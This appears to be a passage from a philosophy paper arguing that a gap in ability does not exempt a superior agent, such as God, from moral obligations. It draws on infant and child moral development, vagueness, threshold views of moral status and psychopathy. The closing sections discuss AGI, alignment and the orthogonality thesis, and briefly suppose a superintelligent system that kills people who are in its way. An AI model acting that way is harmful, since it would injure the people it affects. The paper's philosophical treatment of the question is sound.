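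Sterba compares the baker to Scrooge and replies that the God of traditional theism cannot start out morally indifferent and become virtuous later. This seems right, because the baker's change of heart explains why we forgive his earlier conduct, and a God who was always perfectly good would have had no change of heart. Rubio considers raising the standard to perfection in relationships, but he objects that we have no developed account of what such perfection requires, and that atheists would win merely by definition if they built Sterba's requirements into the standard. But we may not need a full account to doubt that a perfect friend would let someone torture us when he could easily have stopped it.

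The baker also relents before the villagers starve, but many victims of horrors die before anyone helps them. Rubio answers this with Adams's claim that God will eventually make each victim's life a great good to them. Sterba replies that God could have offered his friendship without the horrors.

Rubio concludes that a wrong act cannot be undone, but that someone can atone for failures in a relationship. He uses this to explain how God might be good to people God once failed to protect. But the baker has something to atone for because he owed the villagers affordable bread. If God is as free of obligations as an infant, he never owed Dominick Calhoun protection, and it is hard to see what he would be atoning for.

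## How large is the difference between an infant and a child?

Rubio's argument requires the difference between an infant and a child to be minuscule, and whether it is depends on what we measure. Genes are a poor measure. The infant and the child are genetically identical because they are the same organism at two ages, but so are an embryo and the adult it may become, and nobody concludes that embryos and adults are nearly alike. Years are a poor measure too. The three years between a one-year-old and a four-year-old are a small part of an eighty-year life, but so are the three years between forty and forty-three, which change very little about what a man can understand or do.

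Rubio's argument requires that infants and children differ little in the abilities that could bear on obligation. These plausibly include self-control, understanding what other people believe, feeling guilt, and grasping that a rule is binding. A newborn has none of these abilities, and most six-year-olds have all of them to some degree.

### Do infants judge right and wrong?

The best-known evidence that infants resemble us morally comes from puppet shows. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character that tried and failed to climb a hill. A second character helped the climber, a third hindered it, and the infants preferred the helper. If babies already evaluate others this way, Rubio's premise looks more plausible.

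Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports a study in which 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and included 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, in the analysis. Only 49.34% preferred the helper, about what we would expect if they had chosen at random.

*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) reports more success with slightly older infants and a different story. In it, a bear drops its ball, and one rabbit gives it back while another runs off with it. After seeing each rabbit act four times, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helpful one, for about ten seconds compared with six and a half for the other.

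The preference became unreliable when a rabbit acted out of character. In the next experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite, while the other never changed. Only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the rabbit that had been more helpful overall, and the group showed no clear sign of noticing the change. When the uncharacteristic act came first, the infants showed no preference. Woo and colleagues still consider the general preference for helpers robust, because it appears in pooled results that include failed replications.

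Even if they are right, a preference for helpers concerns how others behave. To have obligations, an infant would also have to be able to guide its own conduct, which these experiments do not test. A dog may prefer a neighbour who throws its ball to one who takes it away, but this preference does not give the dog a duty to help others.

### Rules and guilt at about three

Three-year-olds are very different from infants. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, by their third birthday children often protest when one puppet destroys another's property, and they show guilt after misbehaving. They also judge that hitting is wrong and explain that it causes harm. Guilt is especially relevant because it concerns the child's own conduct, which the puppet experiments with infants don't measure.

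Children of this age also distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces philosophers' interest in this distinction to the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators, who ask children whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* reports that three-year-olds say hitting is wrong even if teachers or parents permit it, and wrong at home as well as at school. But they think it is fine to call a teacher by her first name if she agrees.

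Young children do not yet distinguish firmly between moral and conventional violations. Smetana, Rote and colleagues (2012), in *Developmental Changes and Individual Differences in Young Children's Moral Judgments*, interviewed 70 American children three times over a year, starting when they were between two and a half and four. At the first interview, the children already distinguished the two kinds of violation in most respects, but only the older ones did so when judging how much punishment someone deserved. Over the year, the children came to understand better that whether an act is morally wrong does not depend on what an authority says.

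*The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* covers the same period with 93 children, who watched puppets harm someone, destroy property or sort objects incorrectly. At two and a half, the children's judgements of moral and conventional violations correlated at 0.78, so a child who was strict about harm was usually strict about sorting too. By three and a half, the correlation had fallen to 0.30, which means the older children judged the two kinds of violation largely separately.

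*Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* describes an experiment that bears more directly on exemption. Three-year-olds protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule, but they let it opt out of a conventional one. They seem to understand that people cannot escape a moral rule just by declining to take part. An infant might dislike what the puppet does, but there is no evidence that infants understand this about rules.

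### When does a sense of obligation appear?

Tomasello (2019) says in *The moral psychology of obligation* that a sense of obligation feels like a demand and often arises from something like an agreement. If I break a promise to you, you protest, and I apologise or offer an excuse. An ordinary desire is different, since I owe nobody an apology for changing my mind about lunch.

Li, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2026), in *Evolutionary foundations of social identity*, argue that children learn to act as part of a "we" in two steps, first through joint commitments to particular partners and later by extending the same way of thinking to whole groups. By the age of three, children who have agreed to do something with a partner are more likely to resist the temptation to abandon it than children who have made no agreement. They are also more likely to let the partner know before they leave. If a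 partner stops cooperating, they already give some weight to ignorance as an excuse, protesting less when the partner did not know how the activity worked than when the partner stopped on purpose.

Three-year-olds also follow and enforce group norms. In one experiment that Li and colleagues describe, researchers told three-year-olds that they belonged to Duke, an American university, and invited them to set up a tea party. The children copied an adult's choice of cup more often when the adult said that people at Duke always use this kind than when the adult expressed a personal preference.

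The tea party shows that a child can feel bound by a rule that has no moral force, since nobody has a moral obligation to use the Duke cup. Conversely, an adult who has never felt guilty about stealing still has an obligation not to steal. So although psychologists can tell us when a sense of obligation appears, they cannot infer from this when obligations begin. The evidence is still relevant, because it is hard to believe that a being owes anybody anything before it can understand that some things are not for it to decide.

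### Understanding other minds

The standard test of whether children understand other people's beliefs is a story about a boy called Maxi. He puts his chocolate in one place, and somebody moves it while he is away. Children then have to say where Maxi will look for it. To answer correctly, they must recognise that he has a false belief.

Pooled results from 362 versions of such tasks show that children improve steeply with age. At two and a half, they consistently expect Maxi to look where the chocolate really is, and are wrong more than 80% of the time, more often than if they were guessing. At about three years and eight months they are right half the time, and a year later about three-quarters of the time. The method makes little difference. Children do no better with real people than with dolls, and young children are as bad at recalling their own earlier false beliefs as at attributing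 false beliefs to others.

*White matter maturation is associated with the emergence of Theory of Mind* reports an even sharper contrast in its sample, in which three-year-olds scored 8% and four-year-olds 65%. It links the change to the maturing of white matter, the fibres that connect regions of the brain. So the infant and the child are less alike, even physically, than their shared genes suggest.

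Some psychologists have argued that much younger children understand beliefs but cannot yet show it in words. A 2007 experiment by Southgate, Senju and Csibra seemed to confirm this, because two-year-olds appeared to look in advance at the place where a mistaken person would search. If so, the difference between infants and children would be smaller, as Rubio needs it to be. However, *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, in which two of the original researchers took part, found no such anticipation in 160 children aged about two. Even when the children did not need to consider anyone's belief, only about half of them looked at the right place.

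*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports a larger collaboration's results from an easier task. Researchers recorded where people looked while watching someone who either knew or did not know a relevant fact. The 703 adults anticipated different actions in the two cases, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. The researchers leave open whether toddlers lack the understanding or just fail to show it in this task. Rubio may still be right about toddlers, but these experiments do not support him.

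Understanding false beliefs matters much more for some obligations than for others. Lying requires trying to make someone believe something false, and *False belief understanding and "cool" inhibitory control in 3-and 4-years-old Italian children* notes that children tend not to deceive others before they understand false beliefs. A duty not to lie is irrelevant to a child who cannot form the intention to deceive, but the same child may still know that hitting hurts.

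### Self-control and later changes

A child who knows that hitting is wrong may still be unable to stop. Psychologists study self-control as part of executive function, the set of abilities we use to hold back an impulse and keep to a plan. Children make their major gains in executive function between the ages of three and five, as they do in understanding beliefs. *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* (Devine and Hughes) found a moderate association between the two abilities across 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six. So they tend to develop together, but a child may be further along in one than in the other.

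Development also continues after age six. According to *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood*, children's willingness to benefit others changes little with age when they decide quickly, but when they deliberate first, it keeps growing until they are nine or ten. This suggests that a six-year-old who has time to think about sharing is still less likely to choose to share than a ten-year-old, though it does not show that six-year-olds have no obligations.

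The evidence makes Rubio's premise very hard to accept if "minuscule" refers to moral abilities. Between six months and four years, children acquire most of what we rely on when we reason with them about how to behave. A toddler of two and a half is closer in ability to a four-year-old, but even between those ages children usually go from misjudging what Maxi thinks to judging it correctly.

Rubio might mean that the difference between an infant and a child is minuscule compared with the difference between God and a human being. That is surely true, but by that comparison the difference between a worm and a human being is minuscule too. A difference that small can still include every ability that obligation requires.

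### Obligations that arrive by degrees

These abilities develop gradually, so there is probably no day on which a child goes from having no obligations to having all of them. Children may acquire obligations one at a time, for instance a duty not to hit before a duty not to lie, and a duty to keep a complicated promise much later. A single obligation might also become firmer as the relevant abilities grow. If a child just under three grabs a toy, we might say that the child is starting to owe other children some restraint, but be unable to say whether the child has done wrong.

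Obligations could also be all-or-nothing, with only blame coming in degrees. On this view, a four-year-old who breaks his sister's toy out of spite does wrong in the same sense as an adult would, but deserves much less blame. That is plausible for a four-year-old, but it requires an earlier moment when the child first became able to do wrong, and nothing in the developmental evidence looks like such a moment.

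Criminal law still has to set an age at which responsibility begins. In England and Wales, children can be prosecuted from the age of ten. A 2019 Act raised the age of criminal responsibility in Scotland from eight to twelve, and in Germany it is fourteen. In 2019 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty on children's rights, urged all countries to set the minimum at fourteen or higher.

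The minimum age of criminal responsibility is four years lower in England than in Germany, although English children do not mature four years earlier. Children also begin to feel guilt and recognise moral rules long before either age. A nine-year-old in London who steals from a friend commits no crime, but his parents would be right to tell him that he has done something wrong. The minimum age reflects when a state is willing to punish, which depends partly on how prosecution affects children, so it is a poor guide to when moral obligations begin.

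Some legal systems also account for gradual development. Until 1998, prosecutors in England and Wales had to prove that a defendant aged between ten and thirteen knew that the act was seriously wrong. German courts must still decide whether a defendant aged between fourteen and seventeen was mature enough to recognise the wrong and act accordingly. But both systems exempt every child below a minimum age from criminal responsibility, even though children don't become noticeably more responsible on the day they reach it.

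### Should a tiny difference matter so much?

Some Christians believe that children who die before an age of accountability are safe from damnation. First Things' *Age of Accountability* objects to a version of this belief with a sharp cutoff, using the example of a child called Fergus. If Fergus dies just before he reaches the age, he is saved, but if he dies soon afterwards, he could be damned, although his understanding has hardly changed. A tiny difference in responsibility would then lead to an infinite difference in outcome.

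Sider (2002), in *Hell and Vagueness*, turns this kind of worry into a general argument. His target is the belief that God sends everyone to either heaven or hell, with some people in each and nobody in between, and that those in heaven are far better off. Sider assumes that justice is proportional, meaning that it forbids very unequal treatment of people who are very similar in the relevant respects. He then argues as follows:

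1. A just God would sort people by some relevant factor, such as their good deeds or their faith.
2. Every plausible factor either comes in degrees or has borderline cases.
3. So we can imagine a long series of people, each almost exactly like the next, running from someone clearly fit for heaven to someone clearly fit for hell.
4. Since there are only two destinations, somewhere in the series two neighbours go to different ones. Sider calls them Gallant, who goes to heaven, and Goofus, who goes to hell.
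5. Gallant and Goofus are almost exactly alike, so treating them so differently is unjust.

Sider excuses human institutions that draw arbitrary lines. A college has too few places and too little information about its applicants, so it has to put the cutoff somewhere. A criminal court could similarly justify using age, because assessing the maturity of every small child who hit someone would be slow and unreliable. God has no such excuse, since he knows everything and presumably has unlimited room.

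Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover, so there is an exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Sider finds this implausible, but he argues that it would not help God anyway. If losing one hair in the shower made me bald, I would have no more reason to regret that hair than the one I lost the day before. Likewise, even if the exact cutoff for having faith fell between Gallant and Goofus, it would not follow that Gallant deserves much better.

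Sider's argument is about how God, as a judge, assigns people to heaven or hell. It does not apply directly to obligations, because no judge assigns a child its obligations. Obligations can also come in degrees or be acquired one by one, whereas Sider's conclusion depends on there being only two destinations. Sider has to imagine a world in which people fill every position between the clearly faithful and the clearly faithless. We don't need that assumption for children, because every child passes through the intermediate stages.

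Still, a similar principle is plausible for obligations: if two agents are almost exactly alike in the abilities that bear on obligation, what they owe others should be almost the same. There could still be a first day on which a child has an obligation, just as there could be a first hair whose loss makes a man bald. The change from the day before would be small, since the child would have gained only one slight obligation.

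This principle is a problem for Rubio whichever ages he compares. The difference in a child's ability between one day and the next is indeed minuscule, but so is the difference in the child's obligations. A baby and a five-year-old differ greatly in both. Rubio needs a case where only a tiny difference in ability separates an agent with ordinary obligations from an agent with none, and there does not seem to be one in human development.

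Rubio could reject the principle. Almeida (2008), in *On Vague Eschatology*, argues against Sider that two people may be in nearly the same moral state even though only one is beyond all redemption, and that perfect justice may then send them to different places. He relies on the theory that a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise. However we make "beyond all redemption" precise, someone will be the last person who can still be redeemed, so it is true that there is such a person, even though no particular person is determinately the last.

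A tiny difference can matter a great deal in Almeida's example because being beyond redemption is final, and it is pointless to keep offering help to someone whom nothing could ever help. But a child who is not yet a moral agent can still become one. A toddler who can't quite control its temper today may manage it next week, and its parents can ask a little more of it each month.

Rubio could also drop the word "minuscule" and keep much of his argument, because the difference between God and us is still larger than the difference between an infant and a five-year-old. But then it matters how the infant and the five-year-old differ, and in these experiments they differ only in abilities that the infant has not yet acquired.

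## Is it the size of the gap that exempts, or a missing ability?

Infants may be exempt because they lack certain abilities, however much or little their abilities differ from anyone else's. On the threshold view, an agent has obligations once it has those abilities to a sufficient degree, even if it far exceeds that level. On the gap view, the size of the difference between two agents can by itself exempt one of them. Both views can exempt infants, but only the gap view would exempt an agent far more capable than any human.

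### A worked example

Suppose we could score how well an agent grasps moral reasons, such as the fact that pulling someone's hair hurts them. Let an infant score 1, a four-year-old 4, an adult 10 and some superior agent 1,000, and let the threshold be 3. These numbers are all made up. Rubio thinks the difference between an infant and a child is enough to exempt. That difference is 3 points here, so suppose that on the gap view any gap of 3 or more exempts.

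| Duties | Gap | If a gap of 3 exempts | If the threshold is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant to adult | 9 | exempt | exempt |
| Adult to infant | 9 | exempt | has duties |
| Child to adult | 6 | exempt | has duties |
| Adult to another adult | 0 | has duties | has duties |
| Superior agent to adult | 990 | exempt | has duties |

A rule that exempts people from obligations whenever the gap in ability is large correctly implies that an infant has no duties, but it would also allow a four-year-old to kick his grandmother and a father to leave his baby in the snow. A threshold rule, which exempts only those who lack the abilities needed to have duties, matches nearly everyone's judgment in all three cases.

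Changing how large the gap must be would not fix the gap rule. The gap between an infant and its father is the same size in both directions, yet the infant owes him nothing and he owes the infant a great deal. A rule based only on size would have to exempt both of them or neither. If we added that a large gap exempts only the less capable agent, the rule would be right about the infant and its father, but it would no longer exempt the more capable agent. If it exempted only the more capable agent, the father would be free to abandon his baby.

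### Distance from ordinary adults

Rubio concludes that some agents stand outside morality altogether, and he never proposes a rule for pairs of agents. He could therefore measure each agent's distance from an ordinary adult and exempt those too far away in either direction. Suppose the limit is 7 points. The infant is 9 points away and the superior agent is 990 points away, so both are exempt. The child, who is 6 points away, has duties, and so does the father, who is an ordinary adult.

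This version matches all the familiar verdicts, and experience cannot refute it because no human being scores above 17. But we can test it by imagining different scores. Suppose a drug raises every adult's score to 20, except for one man who is allergic to it and stays at 10. He understands why he should not steal as well as he did before, but on this version he may now steal because he is 10 points from an ordinary adult. Or suppose a disease reduces every adult's score to 1. Infants then have the same score as ordinary adults, so both groups have obligations, even though neither understands what an obligation is.

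A defender of the gap view could avoid these results by measuring everyone's distance from a fixed score of 10, whatever happens to actual adults. The rule then sets a minimum score of 3 and a maximum of 17 for having moral obligations. The minimum is just a threshold, and missing abilities explain it. The maximum needs a separate explanation, and it has the strange consequence that a judge who kept getting better at understanding why cruelty is wrong would eventually pass 17 and be free to be cruel.

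Similarly, if a fairground attendant turns away a boy for being five centimetres too short for a ride, we do not expect the attendant to turn away a man half a metre taller than the minimum. Some rides also have a maximum height, but that is for headroom, and nobody could infer it from the minimum. Rubio's argument from infants to God has the same weakness, because the fact that a small shortfall in ability can exempt an agent gives us no reason to expect that a large surplus will.

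### Which side is exempt?

In the familiar cases, the exempt party is the less capable one. Infants, most animals and people with advanced dementia have no duties to healthy adults, who do have duties to them. Adams follows this pattern when he compares human beings to infants and God to their mother. If the gap between us and God exempted anyone, it would exempt us from duties to God, and God would have a mother's duties to us. Rubio exempts God instead, although God resembles the mother in every respect that explains why she has duties and her infant does not.

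Kant's moral philosophy draws a line around beings that can govern themselves by reason, and small children fall outside it. Critics have long objected that we would then have no duties to children. *The problem of the Kantian line* adds that children would have no duties to us either. If the line excluded everyone under 18, adults and children would do nothing wrong by using each other for target practice.

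A superior agent might therefore try to exempt itself from duties to us by drawing the line above our level of ability. But it would have to show that beings below the line have no moral protection, and few people accept that about infants. The paper argues that Kantians can keep the line and still give children moral protection.

Greater ability does remove some duties. A small child has to hold an adult's hand when crossing a road, and a learner driver needs a qualified driver in the car. These rules make up for poor judgement or lack of skill, so they no longer apply once the child and the learner become more capable. A superior surgeon might have no duty to ask for a second opinion if nobody else could improve on the diagnosis.

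Some moral rules may be partly like this. One reason not to deceive people for their own good is that we often misjudge what is good for them, and this reason would be weaker for an agent that never misjudged it. But the duty not to torture people exists because torture is terrible for the victim, not to make up for the torturer's poor judgement. The victim's pain is the same however clever the torturer is.

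### Which abilities do obligations require?

Strawson thought that we stop resenting young children and people with severe psychological disorders because they are not capable of ordinary adult relationships. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave a more exact account in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They held that people are responsible for an action only if it comes from a process in them that is their own and that responds to reasons. Responding to reasons has two parts:

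- **Receptivity:** the agent recognises reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and some of these must be moral reasons.
- **Reactivity:** there are at least some circumstances in which the agent would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

Fischer and Ravizza require much less reactivity than receptivity. A shoplifter who would put a necklace back if he saw a police officer can control himself, even though the owner's loss does not move him. But a man whose compulsion would make him take the necklace in front of the officer, whatever the penalty, may not be responsible for taking it.

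Their theory is about responsibility, which includes blame, so it does not settle who has obligations. But obligations plausibly require the same abilities. It would be odd to say that an infant has a duty not to pull hair if it cannot recognise any reason not to, or cannot keep its hand from closing.

Other lists are longer but overlap with this one. *The problem of the Kantian line* divides the ability to govern oneself by reason into five parts: holding back an impulse, understanding one's options, having values to judge them by, reasoning from those values to a decision, and imagining the consequences. Allen Buchanan, quoted in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, emphasises the ability to hold one another accountable by giving and heeding reasons. He offers this ability as the basis of moral status, but it is also a natural requirement for having obligations, since an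 agent that can heed a complaint can be expected to answer it.

Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other agents because they have desires about which of their desires should move them to act. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette but want not to act on the craving. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, gives counterexamples in both directions. He imagines deer that, when in heat, sometimes feel a passing revulsion against their desire to graze. They want not to be moved by that desire, but hardly anyone would call them persons. He also imagines intelligent aliens who work out what is good and almost always do it. Their desires never trouble them, so they have no desires about their desires, yet Arneson is inclined to count them as full moral agents.

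A perfectly good agent might resemble the aliens. Most theists describe God as never torn between what he wants and what he thinks best. If Arneson is right about the aliens, this lack of inner conflict would not exempt God from obligations, just as a man who has never wanted to hit his children still has a duty not to.

### Why more ability makes no difference above the threshold

John Rawls used the term "range property" for a property that everything within a certain range has equally. His example was lying inside a circle. A point near the centre is no more inside the circle than a point near the edge. Rawls thought that the basis of human equality was a range property. Anyone with at least a minimal capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of what is good is entitled to equal justice, and greater capacities do not entitle anyone to more.

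Rawls was describing who is owed justice, but a similar property could determine who has obligations. If the threshold were a score of 3, a child who scores 4, an adult who scores 10 and a superior agent who scores 1,000 would all have obligations, though not necessarily the same ones.

Critics ask why differences above the threshold shouldn't matter if crossing it matters so much. Arneson raises this objection against Rawls and against the Kantian view that the capacity for rational agency gives all persons equal status. He compares the Kantian view to a moral theory on which tall beings are better than short ones and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. If height matters, a seven-foot man should outrank a man barely six feet tall. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, reports a similar objection by Stan Husi, who finds it too implausible to take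 seriously that losing a little of the relevant property can remove a being from the higher category while gaining any amount changes nothing.

Rawls and Thomas Christiano have replied that differences above the threshold are a matter of luck and so should not affect anyone's status (Floris 2023, *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*). Carter (2021, *Basic Equality Revisited*) argues that societies construct a person's moral or political status and should base it on whether the person has the range property, not directly on the varying abilities underneath. Neither reply seems to satisfy people who share Husi's worry, because differences below the threshold are often a matter of luck too, and a society could have based status on the varying abilities instead.

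The asymmetry is much easier to explain for obligations. A sign that reads "No swimming: strong current" gives no warning to a toddler who cannot read, but it gives the same warning to a slow reader and to a professor who can read it in twelve languages. Extra reading ability makes no difference to whether the sign applies. Similarly, an agent that cannot grasp a moral reason cannot act on it, but an agent that grasps it a hundred times better than we do can still act on it.

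Even if the critics are right that ability still matters above the threshold, that would not help the superior agent. An agent with a score of 1,000 would presumably have more demanding obligations than an adult, much as an adult has more demanding ones than a four-year-old.

Gray argues that greater ability could lower a being's moral status. He imagines enhanced people who can directly control their moods and dampen their pain, perhaps with light-emitting fibres in the brain. He thinks they would have lower status because they would be less vulnerable than we are. If he is right, they would be owed less protection, but this wouldn't exempt them from duties to us, and our greater vulnerability might even strengthen those duties.

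Another common objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. Ebert objects that a line between equals and unequals makes a momentous difference in status depend on an insignificant difference in ability. Many philosophers answer that the line is merely vague, but *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* distinguishes vagueness from arbitrariness. A threshold is vague if there is no fact about whether some levels of ability are sufficient, and arbitrary if we have no good justification for placing it at one level rather than another. The paper accepts that thresholds for moral status are arbitrary and proposes that crossing one should make only a moderate difference to status, while large differences should depend on how far apart two beings are.

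Arneson suggests that the line could be thick, with a grey area in which a being's status is indeterminate, though he still finds its position arbitrary. A thick line fits obligations quite well, because children seem to acquire them gradually, and a two-and-a-half-year-old may well be in the grey area. But the uncertainty is all at the lower end. If we moved the threshold from 3 to 5, or made it a band from 2 to 8, we would have to reconsider the four-year-old, while an agent with a score of 1,000 would still be above it.

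### Is competence relative?

A defender of the gap view could object that thresholds depend on how capable everyone else is. The philosopher Daniel Wikler examined this problem in a 1979 article about people with mild intellectual disabilities. The law sometimes restricted their freedom to run their own lives, for their own protection. If the majority may do this just because it is more intelligent, then a gifted minority could do the same to the majority. Wikler considered the answer that competence is a threshold. On this view, most adults are intelligent enough to manage ordinary life, so a genius has no more right to take over their affairs than anyone else does.

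Wikler saw that this answer is not entirely reassuring, because society partly determines how difficult ordinary life is. Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes a later chapter in which Wikler observes that people with mild or even moderate disabilities may not seem dull on certain farms but do once they move to the city. The majority arranges society to suit itself, and some people can no longer cope. Wikler concludes that people with engineered intelligence could be within their rights to deprive the rest of us of our rights, presumably out of concern for us. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) defends the liberties of unenhanced people against this argument on classical liberal grounds, but accepts that competent people may restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good.

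Doctors face the same problem when a patient refuses treatment. Den Hartogh (2015) argues in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* that how well a patient can understand and weigh the options is a matter of fact and comes in degrees, but whether the patient can do so well enough for the decision to stand is a moral judgement. The answer also depends on the task, since someone may be competent to choose a diet but not to manage an estate. Den Hartogh would give up the single threshold and weigh the patient's abilities together with other considerations, such as how harmful the decision is and how much it matters by the patient's own values.

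Some obligations are relative in the way Wikler describes. A farmer who sells eggs for cash at his gate may be honest and still be unable to understand the tax rules of a large city. If superior agents ran the economy through contracts that no human could understand, we might be exempt from duties under those contracts. But the duty not to hit people would be no harder to understand than it is now.

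Even in Wikler's most pessimistic case, the enhanced majority would take over decisions about our lives, but as our guardian. He adds that humane governments try to leave people who need supervision as much free choice as is consistent with protecting them and others from serious harm. A guardian who robbed the people in his care would be doing wrong, and his far greater intelligence would make it worse. So if competence is relative, a gap in ability threatens our liberty but does not free the more capable agent from duties to us.

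### Could an artificial general intelligence be over the line?

Rubio considers the objection that infants and animals lack some rational capacity that puts healthy adults "over the line". God's rational capacities are greater than ours, so God would be over the line too. He answers with an example about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI system that can reason about as wide a range of subjects as a human being can. His answer has four steps:

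1. An AGI could have rational capacities superior to those of a human adult.
2. If there were a line, such an AGI would automatically be a moral agent.
3. The alignment problem is the problem of designing AGIs that are also moral agents, and researchers who work on it agree that it is far from trivial.
4. So it is not clear that an AGI would automatically be a moral agent, and the idea of a line is unconvincing.

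The second step depends on which ability we use to draw the line. Suppose the AGI scores 1,000 for reasoning about how to achieve its goals and 1 for grasping moral reasons. If the line is at 3 for reasoning about goals, the AGI counts as a moral agent, and Rubio is right to find this doubtful. If the line is at 3 for grasping moral reasons, the AGI is below it and is exempt, like an infant.

His example is therefore a good objection to the view that general intelligence is enough, but it also supports the threshold view. An AGI with these scores would be exempt because it lacks an ability. We would also exempt a much less capable system with the same score for moral reasons, so the AGI's superior planning would not explain the exemption. A chess program, for example, owes its opponent nothing, whether it plays like a beginner or beats the world champion.

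The same point arises in the debate about God. Huffling objected that Sterba had not explained why being a rational agent is sufficient for being a moral agent. Sterba replied that he had shown in earlier work that rationality, properly understood, requires a commitment to morality. Roughly, he argued that an egoist who counts only his own interests assumes what he needs to prove, and that the only position that avoids this also gives some weight to other people's interests.

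If Sterba's argument succeeds, a fully reasonable agent would accept morality. But an agent that pursues its goals effectively may not be reasonable in Sterba's demanding sense, and octopuses and infants are not reasonable in that sense. Huffling is right that pursuing goals effectively is not enough.

Could Rubio repeat his question about an AGI that also has the moral abilities? Suppose it recognises that a plan would hurt someone, understands why this counts against the plan, and can abandon the plan for that reason. If it carried out the plan anyway, most of us would want to ask it why, and we would not accept its great intelligence as a sufficient answer. Someone might still hold that the AGI had no obligations because it was not conscious, extending Ebert's tentative suggestion that consciousness is the basis of our equal moral status. But then the AGI would again be exempt because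 it lacked something, and the traditional God, who is aware of everything, would not lack consciousness.

### Agents that understand morality and ignore it

Rubio's example may also seem convincing because we imagine an AGI that behaves terribly. Some philosophers doubt that a superintelligent system would, because more intelligent agents should reason better about everything, including morality, and so might choose better goals. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the greatest scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence that intelligence makes people moral. Nazi laws forced many outstanding scientists out of their posts because they were Jewish, and two German Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis.

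Dung defends the "orthogonality thesis", on which an agent's intelligence does not determine its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. He argues that a system whose only final goal is something other than being moral has, in most situations, no reason to adopt a different one, because the change would make its present goal less likely to be achieved. This could be true even of a superintelligent system that understands morality and can reconsider its goals. He compares this to a football player who wants his team to win. If the player stopped wanting this, he might join the opposing team, so letting himself change would be a mistake by the standard of his present goal.

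His article also rejects an objection which assumes that there are objective moral facts and that moral judgements necessarily motivate whoever makes them. If both assumptions were true, a superintelligent system that discovered the moral facts would have some motive to act on them.

The orthogonality thesis is about what a superintelligent system would do. Bad behaviour would not show that the system had no obligations, because an agent can have obligations that it never fulfils. A customs officer who takes bribes every day, knowing that it is wrong, is still obliged to refuse them. Similarly, a superintelligent system would be violating an obligation if it understood that killing people was wrong, could refrain, and killed them because they were in the way.

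An agent that understands moral reasons but cannot be moved by them is a harder case. Arneson argues that the ability to act on moral reasons is partly emotional, and mentions science-fiction stories about beings who are highly intelligent but entirely predatory and ruthless. He also imagines a kind of mouse with human rational abilities in one side of its brain and a fixed disposition never to use them. He doubts that these abilities would give the mouse a human being's moral status. Perhaps we should also doubt that a superintelligent system has obligations if nothing could lead it to act on a moral reason.

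### The dispute over psychopaths

Psychopaths are the closest human example of this case. They feel little guilt or concern for others, but many have normal intelligence and know what other people consider wrong. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopaths in British high-security hospitals did not distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, which even young children begin to do. They tended to judge breaking either kind of rule as wrong even if the authorities allowed it, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed.

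In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a version of the test that made this strategy less useful by making them sort the acts into the two kinds. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, so psychopaths may know which acts are morally wrong. But someone might sort the acts correctly without seeing why they are wrong, just as a colour-blind man can learn which traffic light is red from its position.

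Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths are morally responsible. Neil Levy used the earlier kind of evidence to argue that they are not, because they cannot understand the difference between harming someone and breaking a convention. Fischer and Ravizza would also exempt an agent who could not recognise moral reasons at all. Matthew Talbert argues that we can still blame psychopaths, because a man shows contempt for his victim if he understands that he is hurting him and decides that this does not count against what he is doing.

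Both sides are arguing about what psychopaths can understand and what blame requires. Nobody suggests that a psychopath is exempt because he is much cleverer than his victims. If Levy is right, a superior agent that could not see our suffering as a reason not to harm us might be exempt too, but a less intelligent agent with the same defect would be exempt for the same reason. If Talbert is right, such an agent may be blameworthy as long as it knows what it is doing to us and judges that it doesn't matter.

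Dung's superintelligent system need not have this defect. Its goal gives it no reason to give up that goal, but the same is true of a gangster whose only aim is to get rich, and we do not usually conclude that the gangster is unable to care about anyone else. Stable goals are not enough to show whether the system is unable to care about others or merely unwilling. We would have to know much more about how it makes decisions.

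### Aligning a system and making a moral agent

Rubio's argument also relies on his description of the alignment problem as the problem of designing AGIs that are moral agents. If that were right, the difficulty of alignment would be evidence that superior reasoning does not bring moral agency with it. But Dung says only that the system should have morally appropriate, or at least harmless, final goals. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, whom Rubio cites in a footnote, describe OpenAI's aim as making AGI follow human intentions and accord with human values.

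A system could meet either description without having any obligations, because alignment concerns an agent's aims and behavior, while moral agency concerns what it can do wrong. A well-trained guide dog does what its owner needs and would not hurt anyone, but if it led its owner into a lamp post, it would not have wronged him. Conversely, a human swindler has the same obligations as other adults, even though his goals are harmful and conflict with what his victims want.

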